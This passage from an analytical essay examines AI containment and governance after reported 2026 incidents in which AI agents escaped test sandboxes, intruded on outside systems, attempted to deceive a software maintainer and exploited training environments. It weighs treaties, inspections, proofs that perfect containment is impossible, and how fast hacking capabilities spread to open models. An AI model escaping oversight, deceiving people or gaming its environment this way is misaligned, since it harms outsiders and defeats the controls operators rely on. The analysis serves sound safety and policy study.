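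So MIRI became more pessimistic about alignment and more hopeful about politics. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes both changes, though it adds that the new hope about governments is only relative. The political change probably did more to reorder its plans, since MIRI already thought in 2022 that solving alignment was close to hopeless. Bourgon's evidence for the new hope was that people had reacted more sensibly than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium in Time was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a Senate forum Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

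MIRI remained pessimistic. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Yudkowsky and Soares still believed that a powerful unaligned AI would kill everyone. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), which they helped write, calls human extinction the expected outcome of using anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything. Bensinger and colleagues think "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" could prevent extinction.

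They moved furthest from the idea that somebody should build an aligned AI soon. Bourgon says that Yudkowsky and Soares both think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and would rather find ways to make people smarter and leave the problem to them. In September 2025, MIRI (2025) considered a world with a single AI project under tight international control and a ban on all others, and concluded that everyone dying was still by far the most likely result. If that is right, nobody could safely be trusted to build the AI for a pivotal act, which leaves only the exception that Yudkowsky had dismissed as too remote in 2022, a worldwide halt.

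The same month, he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which they describe many of its numbers as best guesses.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* on September 16, 2026, exactly a year after the book came out. They recap the year's breaches and complain that OpenAI came only "kinda-sorta clean" about its own at the end of July. They also count the attempt to deceive a software maintainer as an Anthropic incident, although it happened in AISI's test of an Anthropic model. The post is far more combative than the one from April 2022. They celebrate "still being alive and fighting", ask everyone to help, and note that the book's admirers range from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon.

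MIRI had turned towards a treaty three years before the breaches, because of how people responded to ChatGPT and to its own warnings. The breaches gave it a vivid example to use in public, but they haven't made Soares much more hopeful. In October he still thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

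Others besides MIRI changed their minds. Alexander (2026) recalls in *Against SURA* that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause had only a slim chance. He thinks they were right to raise their estimate after that, but that some have now gone too far and have no plan for a world in which the race continues. If it does continue, he would want the most careful companies to pause together for as long as their lead lasted and spend the time on alignment.

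### A law, inspectors and a penalty

MIRI's governance researchers published a much fuller draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how the agreement would provide what was missing when companies abandoned isolation.

Countries that signed the draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs, and monitor those above 10²². The ban is strict, since GPT-4 took more than ten times as many operations in 2023. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site. The draft focuses on chips because software is hard to track, while a few companies design and manufacture most AI chips and build the machines that make them.

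American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored run, and a new technical body could pause any run it found alarming. Countries could also demand inspections of covered sites at short notice. Penalties for trying to build superintelligence would begin with measures such as trade restrictions. If everything else failed, countries could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

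These rules are far stricter than anything Toner or Dillingham proposed, because they would stop companies from building the most capable AI. Someone can accept that isolation failed for lack of enforcement and still think that inspections and incident reports would be enough. The choice between these measures and a ban depends on how dangerous the next models will be and whether anyone can control them, and the argument for binding rules covers neither question.

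Under the draft, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that runs the agreement, and its decisions would have to be unanimous. If one of them cheated, it could presumably block a formal finding against itself. The other would then have to act on its own evidence, so the agreement would ultimately depend on each country's willingness to punish the other.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose an agreement that they believe would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. They warn that advances in AI could make it less effective and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

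### Whether legislators face the same pressures

That last admission leads to the best objection to the binding-rules argument. Companies connect their AI because they would otherwise lose customers to rivals, and legislators may decline to stop them for fear of losing jobs, investment and military power to other countries. If so, the pressures that led companies to abandon isolation also kept governments from requiring it. On this view, the history since 2021 does contain evidence about binding rules, because governments had years to adopt them and mostly chose not to.

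Linford (2026), in *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*, reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. Even under a signed treaty, a government might try to build superintelligence if it thought it could succeed before anyone stopped it. Enforcement within each country could also be weak. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or incentives to uphold even national law consistently, though it cites as a success China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside Chinese ones.

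Some people who want a pause have largely given up on the federal government for now. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks that preventing a catastrophe may require a pause or a severe slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He recommends lobbying the federal government only if there is an incident about ten times as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. Otherwise he would press the AI companies to act without government, or ask California to pass a law. Pressing the companies relies on the kind of voluntary restraint that has already failed, although if they paused together, no company would have to pause alone.

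Supporters of binding rules can reply that legislators face weaker pressure than companies do. A company that holds back alone bears the expense of caution and loses ground to every rival. A national law imposes that expense on every company in the country, so none loses ground to another and only foreign rivals gain. A treaty that covers those rivals removes their advantage too, as long as each side can check that the other is complying. The remaining pressure is the fear that the other side will cheat, which inspections can reduce. This is why the preamble to the draft treaty in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the treaty's stability depend on verification.

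The companies are no longer uniformly opposed to global rules. Linford reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for them as Kratsios rejected them. A company risks little by asking for rules that its own government is certain to refuse, so these requests do not establish that either company would support a strict law with a real chance of passing. But they do count against the idea that Washington refuses only because the industry wants it to.

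Legislators also have to answer to voters, who do not profit from the race as companies do. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Those figures do not show how many of them would change their vote over it. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress did demand urgent action after the July attack.

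MIRI responds to the claim that governments lack the will by arguing that they often lack it for a given policy until they suddenly don't. The Trump administration's conduct gives this some support. It came into office determined to dismantle AI regulation, but within months of the announcement of Mythos, it had restricted one company's models and asked another to delay a release. It was improvising and mostly concerned with products, but commercial pressure evidently did not prevent it from acting.

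Supporters of a treaty also deny that countries have an interest in racing. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government that understood the danger would want to join a treaty and help enforce it, out of fear for its own people's lives. The subtitle of Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) likewise states that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

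This works only if governments accept MIRI's view of alignment. A government that believes its own companies can control a superintelligence still has a strong reason to build one first, and will regard a treaty as a sacrifice. The case for a worldwide halt therefore depends on persuading several governments of a disputed technical claim, perhaps soon. Toner's and Dillingham's proposals don't require governments to accept that claim. Even a government determined to win the race has reason to want to know when its companies' agents are breaking into other businesses.

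## Whether isolation was impossible, badly built or never tried

Some people think no sandbox can hold an advanced AI. If they are right, inspectors of the kind Toner and Dillingham want would be of little use, and rules for building better sandboxes would not help, though a ban on building the most dangerous systems still might. Others think the sandboxes failed because careless companies built them, in which case standards and inspections could have prevented much of the trouble. Still others say developers never seriously tried to isolate AI. If so, we can learn a lot about developers from the history since 2021, but very little about whether isolation works.

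### What a useful box has to let out

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that isolation is impossible, using the example of Alice, who has to build a boxed AI's inventions without fully understanding them. They call a perfectly sealed AI "safe, but useless", and think that any use of it gives up the safety. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they complain that people often mistake this for a claim about persuasion. The AI does not have to talk Alice into opening the box, because she gives it influence over the world just by doing her job. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think checking the designs would help much, and compare it to inspecting a machine built by aliens with a strong reason to trick her.

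The philosopher David Chalmers made a related point in 2010. According to Fox's summary in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), an AI shut inside a simulated world with no information about the real one cannot help with any real problem.

How bad this trade-off is depends on what the operators want. Testing whether a model can hack requires letting out far less information than obtaining the design of a new medicine. A developer could learn a model's ExploitGym score from one pass-or-fail result per task. Nobody had to build anything the agents designed. The developer may also want to read what the agents wrote, which gives the agents some chance to influence the reader, but this is very different from Alice's job.

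The trade-off therefore explains companies' decisions to connect their products to the internet much better than it explains the failures of their tests. An assistant that cannot reach an airline cannot book a flight, but a test of hacking against dummy targets can be useful without the internet. AISI's test is a partial exception, because the institute wanted its agents to download tools as a human attacker would. Its staff could presumably have copied many of those tools in beforehand, though this would have made the test somewhat less realistic.

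### The theorem about arbitrary programs

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue mathematically in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible because of limits on what any computer can calculate. The Max Planck Society claimed considerably more than the researchers proved when it titled its press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

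Their proof starts from the halting problem. Some programs eventually finish and others run forever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, which will happen. Now suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker. Given any program *R* and any input *D*, it would always answer correctly whether running *R* on *D* will harm people. You could then use it to solve the halting problem:

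1. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and run them where they can't affect anything outside the computer.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. Ask the checker about the new program. It is harmful exactly when *T* finishes, so the answer tells you whether *T* finishes.

Turing proved that nobody can do this for every *T* and *I*, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

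To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would require the perfect checker, so no single strategy can work for every program.

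Alfonseca and colleagues define containment in an unusual way. Their theorem rules out a perfect filter, which would stop every harmful action and permit every harmless one. It doesn't apply to a sandbox that lets nothing out, because such a sandbox doesn't have to predict anything. They discuss this case, using the example of a machine locked in a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio signals), and object that people would lose the machine's benefits. The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that blocks every action it cannot show to be harmless. Such a filter might block nearly everything, which would bring back Alice's problem, but that is a question of usefulness rather than of what computers can calculate.

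The theorem also leaves open whether people can show that a particular program is safe. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that Pythagoras's theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. They add that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That design would suit today's agents poorly, since much of their work is writing and running programs. But an operator can limit how long a program runs and what it can access without knowing what the program will do.

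To show how hard such questions are in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues describe busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. Among programs with five internal states, they counted about 40 that people believed, but had not proved, would run forever. The example now counts against their point, because in 2024 an online collaboration settled all of these cases with a computer-checked proof, although there is still no general method for programs of every size.

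*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an early draft by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), called containment impossible in principle. The published 2021 version limits this claim to "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might at best make the error rate arbitrarily small, but never zero. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people will not be able to contain powerful AI, noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs.

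Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no test works for every AI, but describe how to build an AI with a guarantee. A second program, the judge, examines each output of the model and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The guarantee can fail if the model runs in a loop, as agents do, because it may never produce a final output to judge. Limiting the number of steps fixes this. But nobody knows how to write a judge that reliably tells a helpful design for an organism from a dangerous one, which is a serious obstacle but not one that follows from Turing's proof.

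Fox doubts even the general result. He argues that containment depends on how a machine works as well as on its final answer, since the machine could reveal a secret while it runs. Under his definition, the standard theorem about programs' behaviour does not apply, and nobody has proved whether a general test exists. He suspects that none does, partly because of Yudkowsky's games with gatekeepers.

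None of the operators in 2026 needed a general test. OpenAI had to contain only a few specific models, on its own computers, while it tested them.

### Negligence presented as power

The law professor Kate Klonick thinks OpenAI's failure to contain its models was quite ordinary. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), written eight days after the company disclosed its role in the breach, describes three reactions to it. Enthusiasts thought the breach happened because OpenAI's models were so capable. People worried about human extinction agreed, and were horrified. Many security specialists instead blamed OpenAI's poor containment, and Klonick mostly sides with them.

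She objects mainly to how OpenAI told the story. OpenAI had turned off safeguards, built a poor sandbox and exposed an outsider to harm, but in her reading its statement was about models so capable and determined that they broke out. She writes that OpenAI described its own control failure "in the register of awe". The apology also worked as an advertisement while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. She doesn't accuse OpenAI of staging the breach.

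She can cite much of OpenAI's statement as evidence. The company called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", described the test environment as "highly isolated" and encouraged other defenders to apply for access to its models. But it also made a less flattering admission, that it was now imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". This suggests that it could have had stricter controls before July but preferred to work faster.

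Klonick thinks a mistaken account of what happened leads to bad laws. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down or slow their systems. She would prefer independent audits of containment, mandatory incident reports, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to outsiders. The bill also includes incident reports, so the two approaches overlap, but a kill switch would not have helped OpenAI notice what its agents were doing.

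She concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". This describes Anthropic's incidents, which the company disclosed the next day, better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about, which even a careful company can have. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants, makes a stronger criticism. She told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often disconnect critical systems physically. On this view, OpenAI's mistake was having any connection, whether or not anyone knew of a flaw in it.

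Evidence published after Klonick's essay supports her more strongly than the evidence she had when she wrote it. According to Axios, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced it to the agents' message board and decided that the test did not need to stop. The company also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which may have taught them to do it. Better containment would therefore have to cover how models are trained as well as how they are isolated.

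Specialists made a similar case to Axios, saying that the weaknesses were preventable. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan, who runs another, said that when safety testing depends entirely on the environment staying secure, the environment becomes the vulnerability. Both men sell security and so have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the record of ignored warnings supports it.

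Each mistake was preventable, but a company may still be unable to prevent all of them. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Preventing every intrusion also gets harder as the number of runs grows. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found intrusions in six. If every run carried the same independent risk, that risk would have to be below about one in 14 million to keep the chance of any intrusion across that many runs under 1%.

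But all six runs resulted from the same misunderstanding about internet access, so someone who had checked the connection could have prevented them all. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of tests like these, recommends that the developer and its outside contractor agree in advance which of them must pause a test and report a suspected violation. Preventing OpenAI's case would have taken more work. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) objects to the phrase "escaped virtual containment" because it lumps together several distinct failures, any of which an inspector might have caught or missed.

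Inspectors would also need better access than outsiders had in July. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) point out that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days to study more than a million message board entries. They could not use the internal model that ran 95% of the agents. OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of data only near the end, and Greenblatt said it greatly changed their understanding of what the agents were trying to do. An inspector who had left a day or two earlier might have reported something quite different.

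Under American law, companies usually pay for harm only if they were negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. For activities such as blasting, where care may not be enough, courts make whoever causes the harm pay, however careful they were. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes applying that rule to advanced AI. A court would then not have to decide whether a better sandbox would have held, and a company that doubted its own sandbox would have a reason to cancel the test.

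### Whether safety advocates talked developers out of boxing

If developers never seriously tried to isolate AI, the people who warned them that isolation would not work may share the blame. According to a commenter in an online discussion about AI safety, Yudkowsky warned in the early 2000s that AI would kill everyone, technological optimists proposed putting it in a box, and he explained why a box would not work. By the 2020s, in this account, the optimists had accepted his explanation and decided not to bother with boxes, which dismayed the safety advocates. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had been right about boxing, but found it strange to complain that it had not happened when nobody had said it needed to.

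Yudkowsky and Soares treat connecting AI to the internet as a sign of recklessness. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they mock the "Pollyannas" who denied that developers would do it. This is consistent with their view that isolation would not be enough, just as a doctor may think that washing hands won't end an epidemic and still be appalled by a surgeon who doesn't wash. But a developer can fairly reply that its critics had spent years calling isolation inadequate.

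The history is a weak explanation of what companies did. The commenter gave no evidence that any developer connected a model because of Yudkowsky's argument, and the money to be made from connected products is enough to explain the decision. Some people also had not given up on boxes. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy on how to balance security and usefulness in containing AGI. Another participant in the online debate remembered people arguing that models like WebGPT should not have internet access. This participant thought safety advocates broadly agreed that a box would not hold an improving AI for long, but did not broadly agree that using one to gain a few months or years was pointless.

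A weaker but more plausible claim is that advocates could have pushed for boxes and mostly didn't. The commenter wondered whether a strong campaign might have delayed Bing's chatbot and ChatGPT's plugins by a year or two, and admitted that nobody can know. Someone else compared boxing to a handicap in chess. A leading chess program would beat him every time even if it played without its queen, but he could usually win if it gave up its rooks too. Similarly, a box that could not hold an AI forever might still hinder it and give operators time to see what the AI was trying to do.

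One proposal from these discussions shows what a serious attempt might have involved. Developers would train a general AI on data that contained nothing about people or computers, and keep it in a sandbox. They would sell only harmless products, such as board games and virtual landscapes, and let alignment researchers study the system. Critics answered that an extremely capable AI would see through the arrangement, and might infer from the rest of its data that people exist. The system would also be a very poor office assistant. No major company built its business on anything like this.

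For commercial products, "never tried" is accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that developers would not box their AI and that boxing would fail if they did. The product launches confirmed the first prediction but could not test the second, because the AI was not boxed. AISI's test could not test it either, because it was deliberately connected. Anthropic's incidents are evidence about its checks on a contractor and about how its models behave when a connection is open.

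The remaining case is OpenAI's sandbox, which had an outside connection, weak monitoring and staff who let the test continue after an alarm. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how a well-built sandbox would perform. It does give some support to the doubt that careful construction will be enough for long. The agents found a flaw that the software's maker had missed, and more capable models will probably find more. A sandbox whose safety depends on having no undiscovered flaws in its connections will therefore become less secure as models improve, even if nobody changes it. Physically disconnecting a sandbox removes much of that problem, but only for work that doesn't need a connection.

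## How fast AI capabilities spread, and which argument that supports

Even a perfect sandbox at OpenAI would contain only OpenAI's models. Yudkowsky, in arguing for a pivotal act, and Schneier, in arguing for turning to defence, both assume that other developers will soon have equally capable models. The breaches of 2026 are not evidence that capabilities spread this quickly, because a flaw in one company's sandbox has no bearing on what its competitors can build.

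The two men also describe different rates. In 2022 Yudkowsky estimated that five more actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the first could. In August 2026 Schneier wrote that any technical advantage the American companies had was "now only a few months' worth". Yudkowsky was counting developers who could build an AI that does not exist yet. Schneier was describing models people can already use, so researchers can measure only the rate he describes.

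### The lag in months

Most measurements compare the best open-weight model with the best closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Under a stricter test, which required the open model to score higher than the leading model, the lag was six months.

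Epoch AI warns that these figures may be too low. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to tests they can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

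The most careful comparison of hacking ability is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It tested GLM-5.2, the open model Hugging Face used to investigate its intruders. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier, and on longer attacks against simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3.

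Schneier's "few months" is therefore roughly right, if a little short for hacking. But these measurements show how quickly open models caught up in the past. AISI says its result does not predict how soon they will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos and GPT-5.5 in April. If the leading models improve faster, the same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability.

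### What Kimi K3 could and couldn't do

Kimi K3 seemed to many people to have completely closed the gap with American models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it on July 16 and planned to release the weights on July 27. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in a ranking for coding the front end, the part of a website or app that users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes the report "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

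In *Import AI 465*, however, Jack Clark (2026) found Kimi K3 somewhat brittle and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. He estimated that it was at least four months behind the leading closed models, with a median guess of six.

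AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights were released. In the first test described by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), each model was given known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and had to turn them into working attacks. The most capable models were able to run any code in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 was unable to in any case. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

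These tests were preliminary, and the agencies could run only some of their usual ones, but the results are still strong evidence against the claim that Kimi K3 had caught up at hacking. However, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts. A real attacker can often try again after failing. The simulated network was weakly defended and unmonitored, as many real networks are.

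The next open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came quickly. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. By late October, researchers at Epoch AI had given GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and it had turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This shows that an open model could build serious browser attacks about six months after Anthropic had announced Mythos. It doesn't measure GLM-5.3's improvement over Kimi K3, because Firefox is a different target from Chrome and a published fix is a useful guide to the flaw.

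### Whether cheap models repeated Mythos's findings

Schneier's other evidence is that Aisle, a Czech security company, reproduced what Mythos had found with a smaller model and a better harness. Anthropic had said that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and it described some in detail, including a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

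*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Aisle's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes the company's first test. Fort cut out the faulty sections of code and asked eight small, cheap models, most of them open, to assess them. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD one. Prompted by a reader's question, Fort also gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, and only one recognised in all three runs that it was safe. Fort says the experiments don't show that open models can find such a flaw and turn it into an attack by themselves.

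Semgrep, another security company, objected that Aisle had made the search far too easy, comparing its method to pulling the needle out of the haystack first. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models, two of them open, the whole file containing each of two flaws and a plain request to find it. None found either flaw reliably.

Aisle's second test partly answers this. Fort built a simple scanner that makes a cheap model write a security briefing on each file, search the file for common kinds of flaw, and then review its own findings sceptically over several rounds. He describes the results in *System Over Model*. Given the whole FreeBSD file, an open model from OpenAI found the flaw in all three runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in all three. Fort then ran the scanner, with a small, cheap closed model, on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code. It produced hundreds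 of possible flaws, and he and his colleagues used other AI tools to check the 30 to 40 most promising. Several were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The project's computing cost under $100 in total.

Both companies tested GPT-5.4 on the same FreeBSD file. It came close in two of eight attempts with Semgrep's plain request, and succeeded in all three with Fort's scanner. That supports Schneier's view that the harness matters a lot, but he goes too far in saying that Aisle reproduced Mythos's results. The second test covered one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and left out the OpenBSD flaw that most of the cheap models had failed to explain. Aisle also didn't test the announcement's most alarming claim, that Mythos could build working attacks without help.

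Both companies sell tools for finding flaws, and Aisle benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. The evidence so far suggests that the ability to find certain flaws was already widespread when Anthropic announced Mythos, but the ability to exploit them took longer to spread.

### Why training is easier to restrict than use

All these measurements concern models that developers have already trained. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain the development of more dangerous models. He works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.

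Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. Governments can therefore find the buildings needed for training much more easily than they can find every small cluster. A finished model is also easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training itself creates many copies on many chips. A country that deleted a dangerous model could not reliably prove to a rival that no copy remained. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent dangerous models from being trained, rather than let companies train them and then try to control their use. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, help substantially in building an AI that could, or do either after modification.

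He identifies fifteen ways in which governments could lose this ability, in four groups, and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of hardware | People learn to fool the monitoring of chips | Too many existing chips are untracked; new chips come from too many factories | |
| Limits on training stop working | | Developers spread training over many small clusters; bans on some research fail | Algorithms keep improving; a much more efficient kind of AI appears |
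| Dangerous models exist | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; one that can survive by itself gets out |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries, or they go to war | |

The ratings are Barnett's judgments, and some are debatable. For example, AI companies' influence might be very hard to reverse once they are the largest businesses in the world. But the ratings are a problem for Schneier's argument that a pause is futile. His main reasons are that countries won't agree and that the companies' money will defeat regulation, and Barnett rates both obstacles as reversible. The changes Barnett considers almost impossible to undo are mostly technical, and many of them have not happened yet.

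The improvement of algorithms is already under way. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. He doesn't turn this into a date, but a rough calculation can. Suppose a model takes *N* GPUs to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of *a* every year. After *t* years it takes *N* / *a*ᵗ. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 advanced chips unmonitored, so the time until such a cluster could train the model is

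*t* = ln(*N* / 16) / ln(*a*).

If *N* is 100,000 GPUs, this gives about eight years when *a* is 3 and just over two years when *a* is 60. If *N* is 10,000, it gives about six years and a year and a half, respectively. The calculation assumes that chips don't improve and that each training run takes the same time, so the real dates could be earlier. They could also be later if governments restricted research into better algorithms, which Barnett thinks they would have to do to restrain AI for more than a few months.

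"Control is futile" then becomes a claim about particular models and dates. It is already true of Kimi K3, since no government can recall weights that anyone can download. For a model that would take 100,000 GPUs to train today, it becomes true between about 2028 and 2034, if governments don't limit research and nobody releases such a model sooner. Before then, governments could still prevent its training if enough of them agreed to. Whether they would agree is a political question that can't be answered from how fast models spread.

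The range is too wide to plan around, and Barnett says nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early by requiring new chips to report their location, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and making developers disclose what their models can do. The same uncertainty could justify almost any restriction at almost any time, so it supports these fairly modest preparations much better than an immediate halt. Someone who considers control futile can accept the whole paper and still say that governments will waste the time they have left.

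### What speed does to each argument

Yudkowsky's argument depends on capabilities spreading fast enough that somebody will build a dangerous AI before governments can organise a halt. But the faster they spread, the less time the leader has to act alone. With a two-year lead, the first developer might spend a year checking that its AI was aligned before using it against anyone. With a six-month lead, which is shorter than the gap AISI found between some open models and their closed equivalents in 2025, it would have to align the AI, plan the act and carry it out before others caught up. It would be rushing a task that Yudkowsky says has to succeed at the first serious attempt.

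The pivotal act would also have to do more than melt the large GPU farms. Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, that would stop them from training a successor but not from running the copy they have. Somebody would have to police small clusters too, which is presumably why Yudkowsky wanted to prevent anyone from networking even two GPUs. If the model can copy itself and find its own computers, even policing small clusters may not be enough. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere, and says even these might fail. So fast diffusion strengthens the case that a pivotal act is needed, but it also makes such an act less likely to work.

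The futility argument has a similar problem. Schneier recommends defence because attackers will soon have the best tools, but the sooner they have them, the harder defence becomes, since defenders have less time to prepare. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as this preparation time, much like Toner's adaptation buffer.

The Firefox experiment is a good example. Defenders publish a fix and then get it onto everyone's computers, but an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. This used to take skill and time, which protected people who hadn't updated yet. If an open model can do it for $1,000 before the update arrives, the fix itself helps the attacker. Software makers can respond by delivering updates sooner or keeping fixes secret until they are delivered, but a hospital that has to test each update before installing it will stay exposed longer.

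Cheap models also help defenders. Fort's scanner cost almost nothing to run, and anyone who maintains software can use it. Between April and July, open models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which favours defenders, who need only find flaws and fix them. By October this advantage was shrinking. Schneier can still say that defence is the best option left, but the harder it becomes, the more reason there is to want the delay he dismisses as futile.

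Slow diffusion would weaken both arguments in a different way. If only two or three developers were near the lead and everyone else was several years behind, governments would have fewer companies to inspect and more time to negotiate. A pivotal act would be less urgent, because the careless rival would be years away, but it would also be easier to carry out, because the leader would have more time and weaker opponents. A pivotal act is therefore most practical when the world has the most time to find an alternative.

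How fast capabilities spread also depends partly on people's choices. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights but could have kept them private, as American companies usually do with their best models. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and it or the Chinese government could delay a more dangerous model for longer. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled", meaning Moonshot trained it partly on the output of other companies' models. If he is right, those companies could slow their followers a little by making that output harder to collect in bulk. None of these choices would prevent a capability from eventually spreading, but adding six months to a six-month lag would double the time defenders have to prepare.

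## Whether low odds of success are a reason not to try

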